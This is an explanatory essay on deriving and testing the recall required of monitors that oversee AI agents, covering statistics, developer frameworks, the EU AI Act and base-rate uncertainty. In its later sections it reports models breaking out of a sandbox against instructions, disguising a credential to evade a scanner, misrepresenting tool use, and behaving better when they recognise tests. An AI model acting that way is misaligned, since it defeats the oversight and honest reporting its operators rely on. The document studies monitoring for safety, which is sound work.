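Teams often save effort by rechecking only the cases where the monitor and the label disagree. This corrects label errors that count against the monitor but misses cases where both are wrong, so the corrected figures are biased in the monitor's favour. The team should also recheck a random sample of cases where the monitor's output and the label were both "harmless", ideally with reviewers who have other evidence, such as server logs.

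### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Most monitors produce a score, and the team picks the threshold that triggers an alarm. If the team picks the threshold that does best on a set of cases and reports error rates from the same cases, those rates will be too low. To avoid this, the team can test the chosen threshold on fresh cases or use a selection method that accounts for choosing and evaluating the threshold on the same cases.

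*Conformal risk control* is the method behind the false-alarm limit described earlier, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* adapts it to misses. The team takes $n$ harmful cases, counts the misses $m$ at each candidate threshold, and picks the most permissive threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le 0.053$$

With 100 harmful cases, the fleet's team could accept four misses. As with false alarms, the guarantee holds only on average, and a monitor that misses four out of 100 could plausibly have a true miss rate of 9%. The stricter version requires a 95% upper bound on the miss rate to stay within the limit, which would allow at most one miss in 100.

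In the paper's experiments on maths solutions, misses stayed within the chosen limits. But the fleet has limits on both kinds of error, and *Learn then Test* is a method that can handle both together:

1. The team lists its candidate thresholds before looking at the data.
2. For each candidate, it tests the hypothesis that the miss rate or the false-positive rate is over its limit.
3. It keeps only the candidates for which it can reject that hypothesis, after a correction for having tested several.
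4. It chooses freely among the candidates that remain. If none remain, no threshold has passed.

The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% risk by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, a threshold that makes no errors would have to be tested on 111 harmful and 818 harmless cases to pass, about twice as many as if it were the only candidate. If the team instead tests the candidates in an order fixed in advance and stops at the first that fails, it needs no correction. This works well only if the order starts with a threshold that is likely to pass.

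Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration cases and the new ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change the probability of the sequence. Independent draws from the same source always satisfy this. For a guarantee on misses, the harmful calibration cases have to be exchangeable with the harmful live ones, but the base rate may differ, because harmless cases don't enter the calculation. An operator can therefore calibrate on a set in which half the cases are harmful. The assumption fails if the calibration cases are staged attacks, or if they were collected before the agents were updated or before an attacker learned what the monitor lets through. Learn then Test usually relies on independent draws, so its guarantee fails in the same situations.

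### Checking after launch

Since every result so far can expire, the operator also has to notice when the monitor gets worse. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe a way to do this with few human labels, based on prediction-powered inference. At each step, a person labels a small batch of cases and an auxiliary model labels a larger one. In its basic form, the estimated error rate is

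$$\text{rate by auxiliary labels, large batch} + \left(\text{rate by human labels} - \text{rate by auxiliary labels}\right)_{\text{small batch}}$$

Suppose the auxiliary labels give an error rate of 6% on the large batch and 7% on the small one, where human labels give 9%. Adding the two-point difference on the small batch to the 6% gives an estimate of 8%. This correction removes the auxiliary model's bias on average, even if that model is inaccurate. A refined version gives the auxiliary labels less weight when they have been unreliable.

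From these estimates, the method calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since launch. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the error rate before launch plus a tolerance chosen in advance. Even if the operator checks the result after every step, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model answering questions, with one human-labelled and 15 machine-labelled questions per step. From step 200, they gave the model harder questions. Its average error rate rose above the permitted level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500. With the human labels alone, it came at about step 530. Better auxiliary models helped more. With GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about step 450.

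That is an improvement, but the delay is still long, and the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so it sets no limit on how long the method may take to detect a deterioration. Because the method averages over all cases since launch, a good record delays detection further. If a monitor missed 3% of its first 1,000 harmful cases and then began to miss 15%, its average miss rate would pass 5.3% only after another 238 cases. At 50 harmful tasks a year, that would take the fleet almost five years.

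The method therefore suits the fleet's false-positive rate, where there are plenty of cases. To track recall, the operator could plant harmful test tasks in the live system, using fake data so that they do no damage. With 20 planted tasks a week, the same deterioration would produce about 13 misses a month instead of two or three. Planted tasks have the weaknesses of all constructed cases, but they can reveal that an update has broken the monitor or cut off part of its input.

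### How much margin to require

A monitor whose true recall is exactly 0.947 meets the requirement and will almost certainly fail the test. Whoever orders or builds the monitor therefore has to aim higher, by an amount that depends on the size of the test. For large tests, the measured recall has to be at least about

$$\rho_{\min} + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\rho_{\min}(1-\rho_{\min})}{n}}$$

where $\rho_{\min}$ is the derived minimum and $n$ the number of harmful cases. This approximation is too lenient for small tests, so the table uses exact calculations for the fleet's minimum of 0.947. Its last column gives the true recall at which a monitor has an 80% chance of passing.

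| Harmful cases in the test | Misses allowed | Measured recall needed | True recall to aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0 | 100% | 99.6% |
| 144 | 3 | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| 300 | 9 | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| 1,000 | 41 | 95.9% | 96.3% |

The team can either improve the monitor or test it on more cases. Going from 56 cases to 300 lowers the recall to aim for by two percentage points, and adding those cases is probably much easier than improving the monitor's recall by that much.

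This margin covers only chance. If real harmful tasks may be harder than the constructed ones, the team should divide the permitted miss rate by the largest ratio of real to constructed miss rates it considers plausible before applying the rule. With a ratio of three, the minimum recall on constructed cases rises from 0.947 to 0.982 before any allowance for chance, and a longer test can't lower it. If the component can't reach that minimum, the operator can try to improve other parts of the system. For example, if faster interruption raised the share of alarms acted on in time from 95% to 97%, the recall required on real tasks would fall from 0.947 to 0.928.

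## What do developers, standards and laws require now?

The fleet's operator had to derive its own limits on misses and false alarms, and published rules on AI testing and monitoring would have saved it little of that work. Some of these rules contain numbers, but the numbers mostly define how severe a harm is or how quickly a system must stop. They seldom limit how often a monitor may miss something.

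### OpenAI's rules for its own monitors

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, contains early guidelines for reinforcement learning runs. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends live monitoring with high recall, a priority alert to an on-call person, and an automatic pause before a run leads to harm. The newspaper reports no figure for recall and no limit on false alarms. A limit matters as much as a recall figure because each false alarm could pause a training run.

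Other guidelines protect the evidence that monitors depend on. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks could learn to hide things from monitors that read that reasoning. Developers should store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds for when this recognition blocks further work.

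OpenAI does say how quickly it can stop a job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November 2026. Each research job gets an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. When a monitor requests a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated and rejects its further requests. The model's output stops within 35 seconds of the instruction.

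The 35-second delay comes from a cache that helps the system handle many requests, so it reflects the limits of the present design rather than how fast harm can occur. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. If detection took 15 minutes, the upper limit Business Today reports for the September breach, that would cut the total time by less than 4%. It would matter more if the monitor caught a fast action immediately.

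Control Room also "fails closed", meaning that no job can get output from a model if the service is unavailable. As Raj describes it, this rule covers Control Room itself and wouldn't stop a job whose monitor had crashed without sending a request, so such crashes need their own rule.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, extends the safeguards from research to internal and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) adds that internal use is monitored in real time for attempts to get around security restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. The only performance figure IT之家 gives for these controls is again 35 seconds. None of these reports mentions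 a required recall.

The 15 minutes that one detection took in September and Anthropic's 17% miss rate for its coding classifier are measurements, not requirements. A slower detection would not have broken any published limit. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports a target of at most 30 minutes between checks, but that target covers how often checks run, not how accurate they are.

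### What a safety case adds

OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a *safety case*, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965 and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include them in their safety frameworks.

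A safety case could include everything needed for a monitor's requirement: the limit on incidents, the paths to harm, the recall derived from them and the test results. But a developer can also write one without any numbers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early paper on the idea, uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to define what risk is unacceptable.

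OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", but Control Room already requires an approved safety case for every research job that runs agents. The standard for approving them is still under development.

Feakins and colleagues make the more basic criticism that safety cases for frontier AI are mostly arguments, made once a model exists, that tests have found nothing wrong with it. They compare this to calling an aircraft safe because it didn't crash in testing, rather than because of the engineering decisions made throughout its development. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when development starts and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. They identify hazards, decide what level of risk is acceptable and change the design to meet it.

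If the fleet's operator derives the required recall early and finds that no monitor can reach it, the operator can still redesign the system. If it derives the figure only after launch, it will be tempted to argue that its existing monitor is good enough. Safety engineers call the resulting document "paper safety", meaning that it only confirms a decision already made.

### When is a risk "acceptable"?

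OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company intends to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, after allowing for "appropriate" safety margins. To decide this, it judges the evidence as a whole and records why it considers the risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification.

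The framework does quantify harm. It covers, among other things, the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or \$1 billion of damage in a single incident. But this definition doesn't specify how rare such an incident must be, and a monitor's requirement depends on that too. Suppose that one attempt a year to cause such an incident gets past all other safeguards. If society will accept one incident in 100 years, monitoring and interruption together must stop 99% of these attempts. If it will accept only one in 1,000 years, they must stop 99.9%.

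OpenAI is more specific about capabilities. It tests models against performance levels fixed in advance, and has treated a model as over a threshold when it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. This adds a safety margin to the decision about when stronger safeguards are necessary, but does not specify how well those safeguards must work.

Critics find this circular because a developer must stop until its safeguards are adequate, and adequate safeguards are those that reduce risk to an acceptable level. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it had restored limited internal access to a model that had got around its sandbox. It had replayed a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. These caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. The result is encouraging,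 but OpenAI announced no pass mark, and a small test can give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If the replay had contained 20 misaligned actions and the safeguards had missed two, the true miss rate could plausibly have been as high as 28%.

OpenAI says AI safety cases can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity" that comes with each new level of capability. This is a good argument against setting one required recall for all future models. For the fleet, doubling the base rate of harmful tasks raised the required recall from 0.947 to 1.00, and a developer can't know a new model's base rate in advance. Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning safety cases into rigid standards, because the argument in a safety case has to fit the system and its setting.

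But neither argument justifies leaving out the limit on incidents. That limit depends on how much harm people will accept, not on how well the model is understood. A developer could publish the limit before training, then use it to calculate the recall the monitor needs for each model and publish that too. If the base rate is too uncertain for a useful calculation, that is a reason to rely less on the monitor and more on containment.

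eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later OpenAI proposal that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The criteria at the first limit would focus on how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows.

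The limits would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Even this proposal uses a number that measures the model's capability, and it doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

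### Who checks the claims?

Outside assessors could make up for some of this vagueness. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

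Several researchers consider the access too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

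Even with better access, evaluators would still need to know what counts as a pass. Besides the claims about coverage and detection, monika_j and Hobbhahn want outside evaluators to test whether the monitors can be trusted, since developers often build them from their own internal models. If an evaluator stages 50 rogue deployments and the monitors catch 48, the detection claim, taken literally, is false. If the claim isn't meant literally, the evaluator and the developer need to agree on a passing detection rate before the test, or they will argue about the two misses afterwards.

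### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, must state accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance through backup components. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

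The duty in Article 15 applies to the whole system. A monitor inside a hiring system has no accuracy requirement of its own, so the provider has to work out how accurate the monitor must be for the system to comply. *Harmonised standards*, technical standards that give companies a recognised way to show compliance, could provide some of the detail. The European Commission proposed the postponement partly because these standards were late.

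Yorke compared 19 UK and 18 EU documents on AI in public services, current in October 2026. Both groups call for testing and oversight. The EU places many of the testing duties on providers but lets them make important choices about measures and acceptance thresholds. The UK documents put more emphasis on public bodies checking their own use of AI. Neither group consistently calls for organisations to report whether answers change between runs, whether errors are shared, or how the system decides which cases go to a person, although some UK guidance explicitly addresses stability.

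That last gap can be large. Yorke applied the same review rule to eight versions of a question-sorting system, which sent an answer to a person whenever the model's extracted score was below 0.99. The share of answers sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, although the versions were about equally accurate. The score wasn't a calibrated probability of being right, and in some versions the software read it before the model had reached its final answer. An organisation could make the same mistake and still report truthfully that people review all low-confidence answers.

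A provider could also respond to the obligation to declare accuracy by reporting plain accuracy, which barely reflects recall when harm is rare. A regulator could object, but only if someone noticed the problem with the metric.

One argument for this freedom is that no single accuracy threshold could suit both a hiring tool and a medical device. Another is that developers usually know more about their system's errors than legislators do. Yorke accepts that such knowledge can justify leaving details to organisations, but argues that they should then have to justify their choices and open the results to scrutiny. For a monitor, a useful justification would show how the organisation derived its recall from the limit on the whole system.

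### Standards for functional safety

Some engineering standards outside AI already set numerical limits on failure, such as the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508. Aviation has such limits too, and Pai's braking example shows how a developer can use one of them to calculate the recall a neural network needs.

The main international document on applying functional safety to AI is less demanding. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report meant to make developers aware of risks and available methods. It sorts AI technologies by whether developers can show that they comply with existing safety standards, and sorts uses by their effect on the final system. It then ranks the combinations of technology and use qualitatively by risk, but does not set a required failure rate for each.

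Where developers can't show compliance directly, the report offers a three-stage approach and expects them to derive acceptance criteria for the stages. This resembles the top-down method, but a technical report is informative, so nobody is required to follow it. The report's introduction explains why the older standards are hard to apply. Developers often use machine learning where no scientific model of the process exists, so they have no independent account of correct behaviour to check the system against. If the system keeps learning after approval, its behaviour also moves away from what the developers tested.

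The table covers the main rules and proposals described here.

| Source | What it requires or recommends | Numeric? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training guidelines | Live monitoring with high recall, alerts and automatic pauses | No recall figure reported | OpenAI; METR will assess monitoring on the largest run |
| Control Room, as described by Raj | An approved safety case for each agent job; output stops on instruction | 35 seconds to stop | OpenAI |
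| OpenAI, governance framework | Remaining risk within acceptable levels | For severity of harm only | OpenAI, with outside experts where it considers this appropriate |
| OpenAI's proposal, as described by InfoCom | Proof of adequate safeguards at each capability limit | For capability only | Not settled |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy and robustness; declared accuracy measures | No | Mostly the provider |
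| UK guidance compared by Yorke | Testing and oversight of AI in public services | Important choices left to the organisation | Mainly the public body using the system |
| IEC 61508 | A limit on dangerous failures, set by safety integrity level | Yes | Assessors whose required independence depends on the level |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards | Nothing binding; methods for AI in safety functions | Qualitative risk ranking | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator adopts it |

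## What can make a derived requirement wrong?

A longer test narrows the uncertainty about a monitor's recall, but only for the agents, kinds of failure and definition of harm used in the test. The fleet's required recall of 0.947 also depends on a base rate that nobody has measured, and adding more test cases of the same kind would not measure it.

### Nobody counts the misses

Operators often estimate how common harm is from what their monitor catches. A low count can then mean either little harm or a poor monitor. Suppose that in a year the fleet's monitor catches 47 harmful tasks that got past the other safeguards. If its recall is 0.947, about 50 such tasks reached it and the fleet had five incidents. If its recall is 0.5, 94 reached it and the fleet had about 49 incidents. Some misses come to light later, for instance when a customer complains about deleted data, but a quiet leak may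 never be noticed. OpenAI has the same difficulty with the monitor on its internal coding agents.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI takes recent conversations, replaces the old model's reply with one from the new model, and counts the undesired behaviour. Across several models in the GPT-5 series, the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors could be roughly ten times bigger. For the fleet, an error by a factor of 1.5 in either direction would put the required recall between 0.895 and 0.982.

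OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The fleet's rate of 1 in 10,000 is per task, so it can fall below that limit when counted per message. If each task involves 50 messages and only one message in a harmful task is harmful, the rate is 1 in 500,000 messages. The method also relies on graders that recognise the behaviour. OpenAI checks its predictions by repeating the measurements after release, so behaviour that the graders overlook both times wouldn't show up as an error.

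### Planning for a higher base rate

An operator who can't estimate the base rate precisely can put the highest rate it considers plausible, $\pi_{\max}$, into the formula for the required recall. The table shows the results for the fleet. The operator can either raise the monitor's recall or keep the monitor as it is and strengthen the other safeguards.

| Harmful tasks per 10,000 | Recall needed if other safeguards stop half | Share other safeguards must stop if recall stays at 0.947 |
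|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.895 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.947 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.982 | 67% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 75% |
| 3 | Impossible | 83% |
| 10 | Impossible | 95% |

Preparing for a base rate of 1.5 requires raising recall by only 3.5 points, to 0.982, but loosening the alarm threshold to do so would also increase false alarms. If the monitor's scores for harmless and harmful tasks follow two bell curves of equal width, and its current threshold puts it exactly at the fleet's two limits, the change would raise the false-positive rate from 0.73% to about 2.6%. The reviewers would then get 70 alarms a day instead of 20.

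The operator can also run fewer tasks until it knows more. At a base rate of 10 in 10,000, running 100,000 tasks a year would produce 100 harmful ones, so the present monitor and safeguards would meet the target. If the base rate turned out to be 1 in 10,000 after all, the operator would have given up nine-tenths of its tasks to prevent 4.5 incidents a year.

Setting $\pi_{\max}$ requires a judgement about how much protection is worth paying for. The sensitivity analysis used a plausible range of 0.3 to 10 harmful tasks in 10,000. On a logarithmic scale, the present system meets its target over about a third of that range. A perfect monitor would raise this to just over half. If the monitor stayed the same but the other safeguards stopped 90% of harmful tasks, the system would meet its target over four-fifths of the range. An operator who is very unsure of the base rate should therefore probably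 spend money on the other safeguards first.

### Recall belongs to a monitor and a model together

Replacing the agents' model with a safer one should reduce the number of harmful tasks, but it can also change how well the monitor works. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) studied this with a simulated car. They trained the neural network that drives the car (the controller) and saved it at five stages. A separate monitor, which did not change, used laser measurements to detect obstacles and brake.

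Terrosi and colleagues ran each controller through 2,400 test scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed the recorded runs with it and counted how many crashes it prevented. They call the share of crashes prevented "coverage", but it corresponds to $\rho r$ on the fleet, because the monitor has to detect the hazard and the braking has to work in time. The second and fifth controllers, which had the lowest crash rates overall, compare like this:

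| | Second controller | Fifth controller |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal traffic** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of crashes prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

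The fifth controller drove more safely by itself, but the car was slightly less safe with it in normal traffic and 18% less safe with more vehicles. The controller had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes were too hard for the monitor. An engineer who combined the fifth controller's crash rate with the coverage measured on the second would have underestimated crashes by 39% on average.

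The experiment doesn't show how common such reversals are. Coverage didn't fall steadily with training, and without the monitor even the best controller crashed about once every three kilometres in normal traffic. Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that reversals can happen, and warn against applying the numbers to real vehicles.

Something similar may be happening with language models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), chain-of-thought monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning, caught less in adversarial tests of GPT-6 Astra than in tests of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Astra also seems better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. On its own, that drop could mean half as much misbehaviour or half the recall. But Astra also broke security and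 safety restrictions less often in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which makes the first explanation more likely.

Suppose the fleet adopts a model that attempts half as many harmful tasks, so that 25 a year reach the monitor. If recall stays at 0.947, incidents fall to 2.5 a year. If recall drops below about 0.84, incidents exceed five a year, even though the agents are safer.

A recall figure should therefore be reported with the versions of both the monitor and the agents' model, and it should expire when either changes. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to assess the monitor and the learned component together after every change to the learned component. They concede that this is much more work than assessing them separately.

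Old recordings, such as the incidents that OpenAI replays to check its monitors, aren't enough for the new test, because the operator needs to know about the new model's mistakes and the recordings contain only the old model's. A better test puts the new model in the recorded situation and lets it act. OpenAI has tried this with 120,000 of its employees' coding-agent sessions, using a second language model to imitate the tools so that nothing real could break. A program built to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones did no better than chance.

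### Models may behave differently in tests

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers three methods. Static evaluations, which are fixed sets of test situations, measure risks that developers already know about. Monitoring gives information about how models behave during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing deliberately puts them under stress. For static evaluations, OpenAI discusses whether the results carry over to real use and whether models recognise that they are being tested.

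Static evaluations, audits and monitoring don't directly measure the fleet's base rate of failures. Developers choose the situations in static evaluations, and auditors look for failures, so the failure rate they find isn't the rate in normal use. Monitoring covers normal use but counts only the failures that the monitors catch.

If models recognise tests, the estimate gets worse. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of its tests and always behaves well in those. The tests then show a base rate of

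$$\pi_{\text{measured}} = (1-a)\,\pi$$

If the model recognises half of the tests, the true base rate is twice the measured one, and the fleet needs a perfect monitor. As $a$ approaches 1, the tests provide almost no information about how often the model misbehaves in use.

Traditional evaluations may be close to that point. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled almost 100% of such evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic. A model that can spot a test when asked won't necessarily notice one unprompted or act differently because of it, so these figures show that results could be distorted but not by how much. They still suggest that operators should build tests from real tasks where they can.

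Newer models may recognise more tests. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. thezvi takes the similar scores to mean that OpenAI is losing ground. That's possible, since a model that recognises more tests could score the same while behaving worse in use, but the scores are also consistent with no change.

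Recall has a related problem. Suppose the fleet's monitor catches 98% of ordinary harmful tasks but only 50% of those in which the agent tries to avoid detection. Its overall recall stays above 0.947 only if fewer than about 7% of harmful tasks are evasive. An adversarial test can measure the 50%, but it can't show how often the agent would try to evade the monitor unprompted, because the testers tell it to. An operator who has no estimate of the share of evasive tasks can require the monitor to reach 0.947 on the adversarial cases as well. This is another worst-case requirement, and it may rule out every available monitor.

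### Failures of a new kind

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't captured. In one case, it was told to post a result only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark it was working on called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and submitted the result to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they couldn't get past the sandbox.

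In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI concluded that each step of a long task can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. A monitor that checked single actions might have kept its measured recall throughout, because the requirement covered only the old kinds of failure.

In the fleet's formula, such failures add a term:

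$$R = N\pi(1-s)(1-\rho r) + N\nu$$

where $\nu$ is the share of tasks with a new kind of harmful action that nothing stops. The known failures already use up the limit of five. If $\nu$ is only 1 in 200,000, it adds another five incidents a year. The operator could reserve part of the budget, but reserving two of the five incidents would raise the required recall to 0.989 and cover a $\nu$ of only 1 in 500,000. No data on known failures can show whether that reserve is large enough.

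Teams can look for new failures before release. OpenAI reports that an automated search through simulated deployments would have found "calculator hacking", in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. This was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, so the method's success is based on a single case.

The long-running model's failures were discovered while it was in use. OpenAI could respond because it had limited and monitored the model's use and could pause it. It turned the incidents into new evaluations and built a monitor that follows the whole course of a task. It reports that improving the model on those evaluations also made it behave more safely in use. But the new evaluations cover failures that have already happened, and a later model may fail in other ways.

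### People disagree about what counts as harm

The standard a monitor checks against can also change. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, is "a living document" that OpenAI revises as it collects feedback and finds new cases. A revision can turn a permitted action into a violation even if the model and the monitor stay the same.

Even with a fixed standard, people can judge the same event differently. In one miss that OpenAI rated as low-severity when it retested the long-running model, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the model tried to access other employees' computing resources without a good reason. Reviewers could call both misses minor if they judge by the damage done, or serious if they judge by what the model attempted.

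Suppose a stricter definition adds 50 attempted intrusions a year to the 50 harmful tasks that reach the fleet's monitor, and the monitor catches only half of the new ones. Its recall falls from 0.947 to 0.72, and the year's incident count rises from five to about 31, even though the agents and the monitor behave exactly as before.

Before the test, the operator can write down how to classify borderline cases, and afterward report results under both a strict and a lenient definition. If the definition changes, the operator has to reconsider the limit too. The person who accepted five incidents a year was thinking of deleted customer data, and might accept more than five failed login attempts.

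### Is an uncertain number worth deriving?

A critic could argue that, with inputs this weak, the fleet would be better off without the 0.947 requirement. Once the figure is in a contract, people will work on what it measures, and a team could spend a year raising recall on staged cases while the base rate remains a guess. A requirement will also tend to be too lenient if it ignores uncounted misses, good behaviour in tests and new kinds of failure. The first two make harm look rarer than it is, and the third adds to the total harm.

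Terrosi and colleagues give this criticism some support. They call it "illusory" to measure the controller and the monitor separately and multiply the results whenever the controller changes. An operator who reused the fleet's old recall with a new model would be doing this.

Their experiment also supports the case for deriving the number. They could trace the change in safety because they wrote the crash rate as a product and measured both factors for every version. Without that calculation, an engineer would have seen only that a better controller had produced a slightly worse car. Similarly, even before anyone has measured the base rate, the fleet's derivation shows that it determines the result.

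The critic is right that the calculation can't yet justify approving a monitor, but it can still justify rejecting one. A monitor with a recall of 0.80 meets the fleet's target only if fewer than about 0.42 tasks in 10,000 are harmful. That rate is near the bottom of the plausible range, so the operator can reasonably reject the monitor without knowing the base rate. A recall of 0.947 is enough if the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, but much of the plausible range is higher, so somebody has to narrow the range before the calculation can justify approval. Anyone who quotes the 0.947 should also give the assumed base rate.

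An operator who does use the number can set a trigger for revising it. At the assumed base rate, the fleet's monitor should catch about 12 harmful tasks each quarter. The operator could review the requirement whenever the monitor catches 19 or more in a quarter. That would happen in about 3% of quarters if the assumed rate is right, and in about 86% if the true rate is double. The count leaves out harm that the monitor misses, so the operator should also revise the requirement after any incident of an unlisted kind.

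Someone who distrusts all the inputs can limit what the agents can do. Suppose four-fifths of the fleet's incidents are deletions, and the operator keeps deleted data for 30 days. If customers always notice within that time, only a fifth of the incidents do lasting harm, whatever the base rate. However, the operator needs extra storage, and data that customers want gone stays on disk for another month.

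OpenAI also uses such limits. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. Limits can fail too, as the hour-long search for a hole in the sandbox showed, so OpenAI continuously tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.
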